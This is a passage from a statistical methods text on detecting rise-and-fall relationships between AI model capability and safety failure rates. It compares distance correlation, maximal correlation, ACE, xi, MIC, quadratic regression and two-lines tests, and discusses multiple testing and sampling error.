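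Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, used ordinary distance correlation. In this evaluation, a model answers a question, argues against its own answer and then gives a final answer that takes both sides into account. Abbasloo tested 21 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and calculated distance correlations between four quantities, including accuracy before and after the argument. The pooled analysis had 1,197 points, one for each model in each subject, and separate analyses of single models had 57 points each. The paper gives the uncorrected formula and mentions neither a bias correction nor a permutation test.

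The bias is small in the pooled analysis. With 1,197 independent, evenly spread points, unrelated scores would typically give a distance correlation of about 0.05. But the points are not independent, because each model contributes 57 of them and a model that is good at one subject tends to be good at others. For differences between models, the effective sample size is closer to 21, the number of models. A test that shuffled all the points freely would therefore overstate the evidence.

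The bias affects the analyses of single models more. With 57 points, unrelated scores would typically give a distance correlation of about 0.21, and a value below roughly 0.3 would not be significant. Abbasloo can safely call some links weak, since the bias can only have made them look stronger. The "moderate" links reported for individual models are harder to interpret without a corrected value or a p-value. These include the links between the change in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and its accuracy before and after the argument.

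## Does Rényi's maximal correlation detect it, and can it be estimated?

Maximal correlation is 1 on the tent curve, wherever the peak is, so in principle it detects a rise and fall as well as any measure can. But it is also 1 for almost any set of models when calculated directly from a panel, even after shuffling their failure rates. Evaluators can estimate it only by restricting the transformations they allow, and in a small panel the estimate depends heavily on the restriction.

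### The largest correlation after any transformation

Maximal correlation removes r's limitation to straight lines by allowing any transformation of both scores. It is the largest r that one can get after replacing capability X with some function f(X) and failure rate Y with some function g(Y):

S(X, Y) = sup r(f(X), g(Y))

Here "sup" means the largest value or, if no pair of functions reaches it, the value they can get arbitrarily close to. The functions don't have to be smooth or increasing. Hirschfeld introduced the idea in 1935, and Gebelein named it in 1941.

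On the tent curve, we can take f(X) to be the height of the tent at capability X and leave the failure rate unchanged. f(X) then equals the failure rate, so r is 1. The same method works for a tent with its peak at 0.75 and for the c(1 − c) curve.

The correlation ratio, an older measure, transforms only capability. It is also 1 on the tent curve, but it is 0 when capability changes only the spread of failure rates. In the earlier six-model example, the average failure rate is 50 per cent at every capability level, so no function of capability helps to predict the failure rate itself. Maximal correlation can also transform the failure rate, for example by taking g(Y) to be its distance from 50 per cent. This distance is 5 points for the two weakest models, 20 for the middle two and 40 for the two strongest. Capability therefore determines g(Y) exactly, and the maximal correlation is 1 if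 the six pairs of scores are equally likely in the population.

The same transformation works for two developers with exactly opposite trends. If f is the distance from the middle of the capability scale and g is the distance from a 50 per cent failure rate, f and g match for every model. Maximal correlation is therefore 1, although xi and distance correlation are both only 0.25.

### Rényi's seven postulates

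*On Measures of Dependence* (Rényi, 1959) lists seven properties that a good measure of dependence should have, and maximal correlation has all of them.

| Postulate | Why maximal correlation satisfies it |
|---|---|
| A. It exists for any two quantities that vary | Some transformations, such as "above or below a threshold", always have a finite variance |
| B. Swapping the two quantities doesn't change it | The definition treats them alike |
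| C. It lies between 0 and 1 | If a pair of functions gives a negative r, reversing the sign of one makes it positive |
| D. It is 0 only under independence | See below |
| E. It is 1 if either quantity determines the other | Use the determining function as the transformation |
| F. One-to-one transformations of either quantity don't change it | f and g can undo any such transformation |
| G. For a two-dimensional bell curve, it equals the size of r | See below |

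For D, suppose capability and failure rate are dependent. Then for some pair of thresholds, the share of models below both differs from the product of the shares below each. Let f be 1 for models below the capability threshold and 0 for the rest, and define g the same way for the failure rate. The covariance of f and g equals that difference, so their correlation isn't zero.

G is harder to prove. *A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations* (Papadatos and Xifara, 2012) breaks every possible transformation into a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic and higher-degree polynomials. For a two-variable bell curve with correlation r, the matching polynomials of degree k have a correlation of rᵏ. Since r is at most 1 in size, no curved transformation can improve on the straight line.

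The size of r satisfies only B, C and G. Rényi showed that r can be 0 even when x determines y, using the curve y = 5x³ − 3x with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curve rises, falls and rises again. Both x and y average 0, and the average of xy is 5 × 1/5 − 3 × 1/3 = 0, so r is 0. Xi fails B, and distance correlation fails E because it is only 0.5 on the tent curve. Maximal correlation has all seven properties, and so does a measure that Linfoot based on mutual information.

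E requires a value of 1 whenever one quantity determines the other, but it allows a value of 1 in other cases too. Rényi considered ruling those cases out, but thought this too restrictive. The example with two developers is one such case. Its maximal correlation is 1, although most capability levels have two possible failure rates and most failure rates occur at two capability levels, so neither quantity determines the other.

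Rényi admitted that the measure is often difficult to calculate, and exact values are known for few distributions. For points spread evenly over a disc, r and the correlation ratio are 0 and maximal correlation is 1/3. The general method is to take a function of capability, average it over all models with the same failure rate, then average the result over all models with the same capability. For the function that attains the maximal correlation S, these two steps return the same function multiplied by S².

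### Almost every panel gives a value of 1

In a real panel, each capability score usually belongs to only one model, so an analyst who can choose any f can set its value at each score to that model's failure rate. In the nine-model example, f(10) = 10, f(20) = 40, f(30) = 60 and so on up to f(90) = 20. The transformed capabilities then equal the failure rates, so r is 1.

This result doesn't depend on the rise and fall. If we shuffle the failure rates into the order 50, 10, 80, 30, 90, 20, 70, 40, 60, then setting f(10) = 50, f(20) = 10 and so on gives a perfect match again. All 362,880 orders give a maximal correlation of 1, so the permutation p-value is 1. The test based on r also had a p-value of 1, but that was because the real order gave r its smallest possible size.

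The sample maximal correlation can fall below 1 only if some models tie on capability and some tie on failure rate. If eleven of 22 models refuse every request, f can take the value 0 at their eleven different capability scores, so those ties alone don't lower it. *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence* (Arató, Katona and colleagues, 2021) describes the sample value as almost always 1 "no matter what the statistical sample is".

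The trouble comes from postulate E. Among nine models with different capability scores, capability determines the failure rate in the trivial sense that one can look up the rate for each score in the table. An estimate is informative only if f and g must assign similar values to similar models, and there are several ways to impose that constraint.

### Grouping the models

The simplest is to sort the models into a few capability groups and a few failure-rate groups, and to give every model in a group the same transformed score. Maximal correlation then comes from the table of counts. Divide each count by n to get a share p(x, y), and calculate

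Q(x, y) = p(x, y) / √[p(x) p(y)]

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares in the whole row and the whole column. Any statistics package can compute the singular values of such a table, which measure how strongly patterns across its rows match patterns across its columns. The largest is always 1, because constant functions match perfectly. As Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013), in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*, explain, the second largest is the maximal correlation. If one of the scores has only two groups, no matrix algebra is necessary:

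S² = Σ p(x, y)² / [p(x) p(y)] − 1

This equals the familiar chi-squared statistic divided by n.

Take three capability groups in the nine-model example, and ask whether each model fails more than 50 per cent of the time.

| Capability | Above 50% | 50% or below |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30 | 1 | 2 |
| 40–60 | 3 | 0 |
| 70–90 | 0 | 3 |

The terms of the sum, row by row, are 1/12, 4/15, 3/4, 0, 0 and 3/5, which add up to 1.7. So S² is 1.7 − 1 = 0.7, and S is 0.84. Chi-squared is 6.3, and 6.3/9 is also 0.7.

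The estimated maximal correlation of 0.84 is weak evidence that capability and failure rate are related, although an r of 0.84 would be impressive. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine models are above 50 per cent, and they give only three possible estimates. The estimate is 0.84 in the 18 arrangements where one group has three such models, another has one and the third has none. It is 0.63 in the 27 arrangements with two, two and none, and 0.32 in the 81 with two, one and one. The permutation p-value is therefore 18/126, or 0.14, the smallest that any arrangement could produce. The estimate also can't fall below 0.32, and it averages 0.46 when capability and failure rate are unrelated.

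The weakness comes partly from ignoring the order of the groups. Only six of the 18 arrangements have the three high-failure models in the middle. The others include steady declines and dips in the middle, but the measure gives all 18 the same score. Ignoring order is appropriate for categories with no natural order, such as hair colour, but here it discards what an evaluator knows about how the groups rank by capability.

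The result also depends heavily on the cut-off between high and low failure rates:

| Failure rate that counts as high | High-failure models in each group | S | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 1, 3, 1 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Above 50% | 1, 3, 0 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 70% or more | 0, 3, 0 | 1 | 0.036 |

The first two rows differ only in how they count the single model at exactly 50 per cent. All three cut-offs are defensible, but an evaluator who tried them all and reported only the last would report a significant result with a p-value that is too low. The evaluator should either fix the cut-off before looking at the data or repeat the search over all three cut-offs for every shuffle.

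Using three failure-rate groups instead of two doesn't make the example statistically significant. With groups of 10–30, 40–60 and 70–90 per cent, the middle capability group contains exactly the models with high failure rates, so maximal correlation is 1 regardless of the rest of the table. But 168 of the 1,680 possible arrangements contain a perfect match of this kind, so p is 0.10.

*A Test of Independence in Two-Way Contingency Tables Based on Maximal Correlation* (Yenigün, Székely and Rizzo, 2011) develops a test from the grouped estimate. When a table has one perfectly matched pair of groups, the test discards the value of 1 and uses the next-largest value, which here is only 0.33. This rule makes one of the clearest patterns in a small panel look weak.

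For large samples, Yenigün and colleagues give 5 per cent critical values for nS² of 8.60 for a table with three groups on each side and 21.95 for one with six. Since S can't exceed 1, nS² can't exceed the number of models, so a six-by-six table could never be significant with twenty models. With three groups on each side, S would have to reach about 0.85 for twelve models, 0.66 for twenty and 0.46 for forty. These thresholds are only rough for panels this small, and Yenigün and colleagues recommend an exact test that enumerates all tables with the same row and column totals. Enumeration is easy for nine models but impractical for large tables, since a four-by-four table of 100 observations has about seven billion alternatives.

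In their simulations, the maximal correlation test did best on elaborate looping curves. The likelihood-ratio test, a standard alternative, was more powerful on simpler shapes close to the one at issue here, up to about 180 observations for a noisy V and about 250 for a noisy parabola. A panel of forty models is far smaller than the samples on which maximal correlation gained an advantage for these shapes.

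### Smoothing instead of grouping

Groups treat two models on either side of a boundary as unrelated, however close their scores are. Breiman and Friedman (1982), in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, avoided this with an algorithm called ACE, for alternating conditional expectations. It follows Rényi's back-and-forth averaging but replaces each exact average with a smoothed one:

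1. Standardise the failure rates and use them as the first version of g.
2. For each model, set f to the average of g among models with similar capability.
3. For each model, set g to the average of f among models with similar failure rates, and rescale it to a variance of 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the match between f and g stops improving.

The estimate is the correlation between the final f and g. Plotting f against capability also shows the shape of the relationship, which none of the measures in the previous sections show.

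A simple version of step 2 is to average each model with its immediate neighbours. In the nine-model example this gives 25, 37, 57, 73, 80, 73, 53, 33 and 25, which rise and fall more smoothly than the original failure rates. The correlation between these averages and the failure rates is 0.98, but each average includes the model's own failure rate, so even a random order would typically give about 0.5. The narrower the window, the more of the estimate is due to chance. With a window of one model, every average would be that model's own failure rate, and the correlation would be 1 for any order.

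Breiman and Friedman expected ACE's repeated smoothing to inflate its estimates, but they found surprisingly little inflation. They simulated points from a noisy wave with a true maximal correlation of 0.8165. Across 100 data sets of 200 points each, ACE's estimates averaged 0.808, compared with 0.814 when using the right transformations, known in advance. With 100 points per data set, ACE's average was only 0.005 below the average from the known transformations.

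Neither sample size is close to that of a panel of models. With ten points from a noisy straight line, Rainio's ACE estimates averaged 0.803, while r averaged 0.692 and the true value was 0.707. The average ACE estimate fell to 0.739 with 100 points and 0.709 with a thousand. When the scores are unrelated, some upward bias remains even in large samples. With 1,000 independent points, the ACE estimate exceeded 0.116 in 5 per cent of simulations. The corresponding threshold for r is only a little over half that.

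ACE can find real changes of direction when there is enough data. Breiman and Friedman used it to model house prices in 506 districts around Boston from thirteen predictors, including air pollution. An earlier analysis had assumed that pollution affected the logarithm of the price in proportion to the square of the nitrogen oxide level. The transformation that ACE found rose at low levels of pollution and then fell. A single coefficient would have hidden this change of direction, which made it hard to put a simple price on clean air.

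Breiman and Friedman proved convergence only for a narrow class of smoothers, although they saw the algorithm fail just once in more than a thousand runs, on contrived data. They also proved only a weak form of the claim that the estimated transformations approach the true ones as the sample grows. Garbett, describing the current R implementation in *acepack*, writes that a related method in the same package works better when the correlation is low.

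For a panel of models, it is safest to fix the smoother in advance and rerun the whole algorithm for each shuffle of the failure rates. As with distance correlation, this makes the test valid despite the inflation, but not powerful. Rainio found that maximal correlation was the strongest measure for nonmonotone relationships with at least 100 observations, but recommended distance correlation for fewer than 50.

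### A small family of curves

An analyst can also allow only a few simple transformations. For a single rise and fall, the most obvious choice is a quadratic in capability, with the failure rate left untransformed. In the nine-model example, the best quadratic is proportional to −(capability − 50)². With capability measured in tens of points from the centre and failure in percentage points, its correlation with the failure rates is 1,300/√(308 × 6,000), or 0.956.

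The quadratic fit gives strong evidence that failure rates are related to capability. The best quadratic has a squared correlation of 0.914 with the failure rates in their real order, but the average would be 0.25 if they were shuffled. The standard F-test, which assumes that unrelated failure rates would be normally distributed, gives a p-value of about 0.0006, compared with 0.14 in the first grouped analysis of the same nine models. The p-value is much smaller because the quadratic uses the order and spacing of the capability scores and has only two adjustable features, slope and curvature.

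The quadratic works well here only because the example suits it. On the tent curve, the best quadratic has a correlation with the failure rate of 0.97 if the peak is in the middle, 0.88 if it is at 0.75 and 0.87 if it is at 0.9, all fairly close to the true value of 1. On Rényi's curve, 5x³ − 3x, the correlation is exactly 0 for any straight line or parabola over that range. An evaluator who expected failures to rise, fall and rise again would need to allow a cubic, but a cubic would also fit shuffled data better than a quadratic does.

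Papadatos and Xifara show when polynomials are enough to give the exact maximal correlation. The main condition is that the average of any power of one score, among cases with a given value of the other, is a polynomial in that value, with degree no higher than the power. The bivariate normal distribution meets this condition, but they stress that only very particular distributions do. There is no reason to expect capability scores and failure rates to meet it, so the best quadratic gives only a lower limit on the population maximal correlation.

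### Does it equal 1 too easily?

Even with unlimited data, a maximal correlation of 1 may not indicate a strong relationship. *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis* (Domanovitz and Erez, 2019) gives the example of two long binary numbers that are random except that they share their last digit. Both are odd or both are even, so coding each as 0 if even and 1 if odd gives a correlation of 1. Yet as the numbers get longer, their scatter plot approaches an evenly filled square, as it would if they were independent.

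Something similar could happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose that 1 per cent of models are too weak to produce any usable output and so never fail, while every other model fails at least occasionally, at a rate unrelated to its capability. Let f be 1 for the very weak models and 0 for the rest, and let g be 1 for a failure rate of exactly zero and 0 otherwise. Then f and g are always equal, so the maximal correlation is 1, even though capability doesn't predict the failure rate of the other 99 per cent.

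Domanovitz and Erez's remedy is to restrict g but not f. They argue that if the aim is to predict failures from capability, there is no reason to limit how one transforms capability. But the transformation of the failure rate should be reversible, so that a prediction of g(Y) is also a prediction of Y. They require g to increase with a slope always between κ and 1/κ, where the analyst chooses κ between 0 and 1.

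This constrained version is still 1 on the tent curve, because g can leave the failure rate unchanged. In general it is 1 only if capability determines the failure rate, and 0 only if the two are independent. It is below 1 for the two developers with opposite trends, because g can no longer map failure rates of 10 and 90 per cent to the same value. It is also below 1 in the example with the very weak models, because the minimum slope makes g preserve the differences among the remaining models, which capability cannot predict. Requiring only that g never decrease would not be enough in that example, because g could then jump from 0 to 1 just above a failure rate of zero and stay there. Setting κ to 1 makes g a straight line and gives the correlation ratio, which misses changes in spread.

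Leo Breiman had rejected a restriction to monotone transformations in an earlier debate. He could think of few cases that called for one, and pointed out that an unexpected change of direction can lead to a discovery. He added that if the right transformation is monotone, an unrestricted method will produce something close to it anyway.

Domanovitz and Erez's simulations show how that can go wrong with more than one predictor. They tried to predict a number between 0 and 1 from its remainder after division by 0.2, measured precisely, and from its cube, measured with much more noise. ACE relied almost entirely on the remainder. This maximised the correlation, but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 all have the same remainder, whereas the noisy cube gives at least a rough idea of the number.

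Breiman's argument is more persuasive for capability than for failure rates. A rise and fall requires f to change direction, which the constrained version allows. If g changed direction, it would give a very safe model and a very unsafe one similar values, which nobody choosing a model would accept. The unrestricted measure is still useful for finding out whether two scores are related at all, as Domanovitz and Erez also acknowledge.

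Their constraint doesn't solve the estimation problem, however, because f is still unrestricted. It can equal each model's failure rate, so the measure is still 1 for any panel with distinct capability scores. An analyst would have to smooth or group capability as well. Domanovitz and Erez know of no efficient way to compute the constrained measure exactly, so they approximate it with a modified form of ACE.

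### Is the measure too unstable?

Móri and Székely object to Rényi's postulates themselves. They propose four axioms instead, which Arató and colleagues set out. A measure of dependence should

- be 0 only under independence,
- stay the same if one shifts, reverses or changes the units of either score,
- be 1 only if the scores lie on a sloping straight line, and
- change only slightly if the joint distribution of the scores changes slightly.

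Distance correlation satisfies all four of Móri and Székely's axioms. Maximal correlation fails the last one, continuity. Móri and Székely proved that any measure satisfying Rényi's postulate F and their other axioms must fail it too.

As in the nine-model example, a panel treated as a complete population has a maximal correlation of 1. As panels from a source grow, their distribution approaches that of the source, but their maximal correlation stays at 1. A continuous measure would therefore also have to be 1 for the source, even if capability and failure rate were independent there, which would contradict postulate D.

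The population value itself can also be unstable. In the earlier example, very weak models make up 1 per cent of the population and never fail. If one in a hundred of the other models also never failed, maximal correlation would drop from 1 to 0.71. That change affects almost no models, and nobody could distinguish the two populations by evaluating forty models.

For the tent curve, Rényi's postulate E requires a value of 1 because capability determines the failure rate, but Móri and Székely's third axiom rules out 1 because the points don't lie on a straight line. Someone who wants to measure how predictable failures are would side with Rényi and find distance correlation's value of 0.5 misleading. But there is good reason to prefer continuity if the measure has to be estimated reliably from a small panel.

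A measure can be usable without being continuous. The population value of Chatterjee's xi is also 1 whenever capability determines the failure rate, so the same argument shows that xi isn't continuous. It is still usable because its sample formula compares each model with its neighbour in capability and never treats the panel as a complete population. Arató and colleagues say that analysts need not discard every measure with this weakness, as long as they are aware of it.

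Fixed groups largely remove the instability, because small changes in the shares of models in a table change its singular values only slightly, as long as no group is nearly empty. But the result then depends on the groups as well as the models, which is why the same nine failure rates could give 0.63, 0.84 or 1.

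## How many models does detection take, and does a test built for a rise and fall do better?

If half the variation in failure rates is noise, the general dependence measures need about forty models to detect a rise and fall with 80 per cent power. A quadratic regression needs about fifteen because the analyst assumes the shape in advance. If that assumption is wrong, the regression can miss a real pattern or produce a fall that isn't in the data.

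### Power with 20 to 100 models

Zhang ran 5,000 simulations for each of several relationships and sample sizes. In the three relationships relevant here, x takes values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Z is standard normal noise.

- **Parabola:** y = x² + 0.3Z. Noise makes up 50 per cent of the variance of y.
- **Wave:** y = cos(2πx) + 0.75Z. Noise makes up 53 per cent.
- **Straight line:** y = x + Z. Noise makes up 75 per cent.

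The parabola falls and then rises, but turning it upside down would change none of the results. The wave falls, rises, falls and rises again. The table gives the power of each test at the 5 per cent level. The last column uses the larger of xi's values in the two directions, x to y and y to x.

| Relationship | Points | D | R | τ* | Symmetrised ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 20 | 0.282 | 0.213 | 0.252 | 0.456 |
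| Parabola | 40 | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.762 | 0.817 |
| Parabola | 60 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Parabola | 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Wave | 20 | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.283 |
| Wave | 40 | 0.139 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.765 |
| Wave | 60 | 0.206 | 0.154 | 0.172 | 0.931 |
| Wave | 100 | 0.534 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.992 |
| Straight line | 20 | 0.521 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.247 |
| Straight line | 40 | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.883 | 0.440 |
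| Straight line | 100 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.796 |

With 20 points on the parabola, xi does best but still misses the relationship more than half the time. With 40, all four tests have a power of roughly 0.8, and by 60 the other three do better than xi. D overtook xi at around 20 models on noise-free panels, so it needs more models to do so when there is noise.

The wave is about as noisy as the parabola, but it changes direction three times. With 40 points, the extra turns barely affect xi's power but cut D's from 0.772 to 0.139. On the straight line, xi is by far the weakest of the four tests. The choice between D and xi therefore depends on how often the evaluator expects the failure rate to change direction. An evaluator who used xi to test only whether failure rate depends on capability, and not the reverse, would get somewhat more power than the table shows, because the threshold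 for significance would drop from about 1.95 standard deviations to 1.64.

Zhang did not test distance correlation, but the statistic in the R column is the squared distance covariance of the ranks times a constant. A distance correlation test on ranks would therefore have a power of about 0.21 with 20 points on the parabola, less than half that of xi. This counts against Rainio's advice to use distance correlation for nonmonotone data with fewer than 50 observations. Rainio did not compare distance correlation with D or xi, and the published power curves for 10 to 50 points are for a noisy straight line. On that line, r had the most power, followed closely by distance correlation and rho. Maximal correlation had the least, although it did best on nonmonotone patterns in large samples.

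Chatterjee's simulations used 100 points and six patterns, none of them a single rise and fall. Xi had more power than distance correlation and three other tests on a W-shaped curve and a rapid wave, but less on a straight line, a circle and a pattern in which only the spread of y changed. The last result makes xi a poor choice for checking whether failure rates become more varied as capability grows.

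### Why no test is strong against every pattern

Nine models have 362,880 possible orders, and a permutation test at the 5 per cent level can count at most 18,144 of them as significant. A test that has reached this limit can add orders of one kind only by dropping others. A test based on rho counts orders that rise or fall almost steadily, while one based on xi counts orders with many different patterns. In the nine-model example, 3,248 orders have a xi at least as high as the observed value. They include all 254 orders that rise and then fall without a break, all 254 that fall and then rise without a break, and about 2,700 others.

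Simon and Tibshirani (2014) made this "no free lunch" objection to the maximal information coefficient (MIC) in *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets"*. To calculate MIC, one draws a grid over the scatter plot, measures how much a point's column reveals about its row, and rescales the result so that it can be at most 1. MIC is the highest value across all permitted grids. Its inventors wanted it to give similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different shapes, a property they call equitability.

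In Simon and Tibshirani's simulations of eight patterns, MIC had less power than distance correlation on every pattern except a rapid sine wave. It also had less power than r on a straight line.

MIC is especially unsuitable for small panels. The usual limit on the number of cells in a grid is n^0.6 for n models, which is six for twenty models and nine for forty. For nine models the limit would be below four, so common software raises it to four, allowing only two rows and two columns. In the nine-model example, the best such grid separates the weakest model, which also has the lowest failure rate, from the other eight, giving an MIC of 0.50. MIC is at least 0.50 whenever the weakest or strongest model has the highest or lowest failure rate. This happens in 42 per cent of possible orders, so the permutation p-value is at least 0.42.

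Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence*, found evidence of a trade-off between power and equitability. They explain that the maximum over many grids tends to be high even for unrelated data. For testing independence, they instead recommend the total information coefficient, which adds up the values from all the grids and was among the most powerful tests in their comparison. MIC is intended for ranking the relationships in a data set with hundreds or thousands of variables, but an evaluator with one capability score and one failure rate has only one relationship.

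MIC can be high even when the data are very noisy. Chatterjee simulated 200 points in two round clouds, one at the lower left and one at the upper right. MIC was 1.00 and the ACE estimate of maximal correlation was 0.99, although x and y were unrelated within each cloud. Xi was 0.48. A panel of weak older models and strong newer ones could produce a similar plot.

Tests still perform differently on large samples. Yang, Azadkia and Wang (2026), in *Coverage correlation*, compared six tests on patterns of 1,000 points. Xi did best on a wave and a zigzag, and their new measure beat it on circles, spirals and loops. Distance correlation, HSIC and a third test that relies on permutations each did poorly on at least one pattern.

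### Quadratic regression

An evaluator who expects one rise and one fall can use the whole allowance on that shape. The simplest way is to fit a parabola,

failure rate = a + b × capability + c × capability² + noise

and compare it with a flat line. If the parabola explains a share R² of the variance, the test statistic is

F = (R²/2) / [(1 − R²)/(n − 3)]

For the nine-model example, the previous section's R² of 0.914 gives an F-statistic of 32 on 2 and 6 degrees of freedom, which yields the p-value of about 0.0006 reported there.

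The F-test has much more power than the general measures when its assumption is right. For Zhang's parabola, a standard power calculation gives the F-test a power of about 0.55 with ten points, 0.81 with fifteen and 0.93 with twenty. The best of the four general measures reached 0.456 with twenty points. If noise made up only a quarter of the variance, the F-test would have a power above 0.9 with ten points.

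These figures are a best case, because the true curve is a parabola and the noise is normal. On Zhang's wave, the best parabola explains less than 3 per cent of the variance, so the F-test would usually miss the relationship even with 100 points.

A significant F-test shows that failure rates are related to capability, but not that they ever fall, because a parabola can also fit a curve that only rises.

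### Testing whether failures really fall

Researchers often claim a rise and fall if the squared term is significant and the fitted peak is within the range of the data. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, object that the peak may be so close to the edge that the fall beyond it could be due to chance. Their test uses the slope of the parabola, b + 2c × capability, at both ends of the range:

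1. Test whether the slope at the lowest capability is above zero.
2. Test whether the slope at the highest capability is below zero.
3. Conclude that there is a rise and fall only if both one-sided tests are significant at the 5 per cent level.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing because both have to succeed. An equivalent check is whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the peak lies entirely inside the range.

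Lind and Mehlum illustrate this with income inequality and national income in 29 countries. The squared term had an absolute t-value of 2.89, but the t-value for the fall at the highest incomes was only 1.85, with a p-value of about 0.03. The evidence for a rise and fall was therefore weaker than the squared term suggested.

The nine-model example easily passes the test for a rise and fall. The slope is +3.4 percentage points per point of capability at the weak end and −3.4 at the strong end, each with a standard error of 0.44. The test at each end has a p-value of about 0.0001, and the 90 per cent interval for the peak runs from 47 to 53.

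Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, rejects Lind and Mehlum's test, along with simpler uses of the quadratic, because they are all valid only if the true curve is a parabola. Suppose nine models, evenly spaced in capability, have failure rates of 10, 40, 60, 70, 75, 78, 80, 81 and 82 per cent. The rates rise quickly and then level off, but they never fall. The best-fitting parabola explains 97 per cent of the variance, yet it peaks at a capability of 71 and then turns down. This fall is significant by Lind and Mehlum's test (p = 0.013).

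The false fall at the high end of the scale comes from the data at the low end. A parabola steep enough to follow the early rise cannot then stay level, so it bends down. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found this problem in a study of 188 workers, which had reported that supervisors rated creativity highest at moderate AI use. On the seven-point scale for AI use, 38 per cent of the workers were near the bottom and fewer than 10 per cent near the top. When Simonsohn left out the workers with the lowest use, the downturn among the heaviest users disappeared, although the data on those users had not changed.

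The general reason, according to Kostyshak's *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* (2017), is that least squares fits the curve best where there are the most data, so the curve's shape where data are sparse may reflect data from elsewhere on the scale. In a panel with many mid-range models and only two or three very capable ones, the parabola's fall may depend mainly on the mid-range models.

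Fitting a parabola can also miss a real fall. If the peak of the tent curve is more than 94 per cent of the way along the capability scale, the best-fitting parabola rises over the whole range. Lind and Mehlum's test would then miss the fall, however many models were included. This could happen with real data, since the robot planners' rate of dangerous plans fell only over the last few points of the feasibility scale.

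### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative is to fit one straight line to the weaker models and another to the stronger ones. There is a rise and fall if the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. The lines don't have to meet, because they estimate the average slope on each side, not the curve's shape.

The main difficulty is choosing where to divide the models. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the dividing point to strengthen the weaker of the two lines, which weakens the other. In Simonsohn's simulations, this gave the most power, and dividing the data at the peak of a fitted parabola gave the least. Adding a third line for a flat middle section also greatly reduced power.

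In the nine-model example, if the peak model is grouped with the weaker models, the slopes are +1.9 and −2.0 points for each point of capability, and both are significant (t = 9.3 and −6.9). In the panel whose failure rates level off, every division gives two rising lines, so the test correctly detects no fall. In the study of AI use and creativity, the two-lines p-value was 0.81.

This protection reduces power, because each line uses only about half the models. For Zhang's parabola with 20 points, a rough calculation gives a power of about 0.5, even if the analyst knows where the turning point is. Xi has about the same power, but a significant result from this test is better evidence of a rise and fall, since xi could also be high for a steady trend.

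Unequal noise is another problem. Simonsohn reports an example, found by a reader, in which one part of the curve was noisier than the other and the test gave false positives about 20 per cent of the time. Robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary, fixed this. Failure rates usually have unequal noise, as explained below, so an evaluator should use robust standard errors, but they are unreliable when a line has only four or five points.

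Kostyshak's test fits a flexible curve, rather than a parabola or straight lines, and measures how much smoothing the curve needs before it has at most one turning point of the expected kind. If the curve needs a lot of smoothing, the test rejects a single U (or, for failures, a single rise and fall). The null hypothesis is that the relationship has this shape. A small panel will rarely provide enough evidence to reject it, so a non-significant result would be only weak evidence for the shape.

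The right test depends on the claim. To rebut a report that capability and safety are unrelated, an evaluator only has to show that they are dependent, and the quadratic F-test can do this even if the true curve isn't a parabola. In the panel that levels off, the F-test correctly detects that failures depend on capability. Simonsohn's criticism applies when an evaluator also claims that the most capable models are becoming safer, which requires a significant fall in failures among those models.

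### What a shape test misses, and what can mislead it

The p-values above assume that the evaluator chose the shape before seeing the data. Almost any scatter plot of nine models suggests some curve, and a test of that curve on the same nine models will tend to find it. An evaluator who has already looked at the plot can still fit the parabola, but needs new models to test it.

A quadratic regression also misses patterns outside its assumed shape, such as Zhang's wave or the growing spread in the earlier panel of six models, for which F is zero.

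One unusual model can determine the whole curve, as AutoGLM does among the eight phone agents because its general score is so low. In a parabola fitted to the agents' unsafe rates, AutoGLM's leverage, the share of its fitted value that comes from its own unsafe rate, is 0.99, so the curve has to pass almost exactly through AutoGLM's point whatever its unsafe rate. Evaluators should therefore refit the curve without each of the weakest and strongest models in turn. The nine-model example passes this check because, whichever model is left out, the other eight still rise and fall without interruption.

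### Trying several measures

An evaluator who calculates several measures and reports the most significant one will get false alarms more than 5 per cent of the time. The rate depends on how much the tests overlap. Zhang proved that when the two scores are independent, rho and xi are uncorrelated and, in large samples, independent of each other. Running both tests at the 5 per cent level therefore gives a false alarm nearly 10 per cent of the time, and adding xi in the reverse direction raises this to about 14 per cent. Running D, R and τ* together raises the rate less, because they measure much the same thing.

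One solution is to treat the whole search as a single test. For each shuffle of the failure rates, the evaluator calculates every measure's p-value and keeps the smallest. The final p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is no higher than the smallest from the real data. Zhang's combined tests, described earlier, work in a similar way. With 20 points, the combination of xi and Kendall's tau had a power of 0.364 on the parabola, 0.562 on the straight line and 0.198 on the wave, compared with 0.456, 0.564 and 0.283 for the best single measure on each shape. The combination is a reasonable choice for an evaluator with no particular shape in mind.

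Testing several safety benchmarks has the same effect. With ten unrelated benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.005 here. In the nine-model example, the xi result would then no longer be significant (p = 0.009), but the quadratic result still would be (p = 0.0006). Choosing a capability score or excluding models after seeing the results also counts as extra testing.

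### Failure rates contain sampling error

A measured failure rate is only an estimate. If a model's true failure rate is p and the evaluator tests it on k independent prompts, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/k]

With 100 prompts, the standard error of a measured failure rate is five percentage points for a model that fails half the time and one point for a model that fails 1 per cent of the time. The noise is therefore greatest for models with failure rates near 50 per cent, and unequal noise of this kind caused trouble for the two-lines test.

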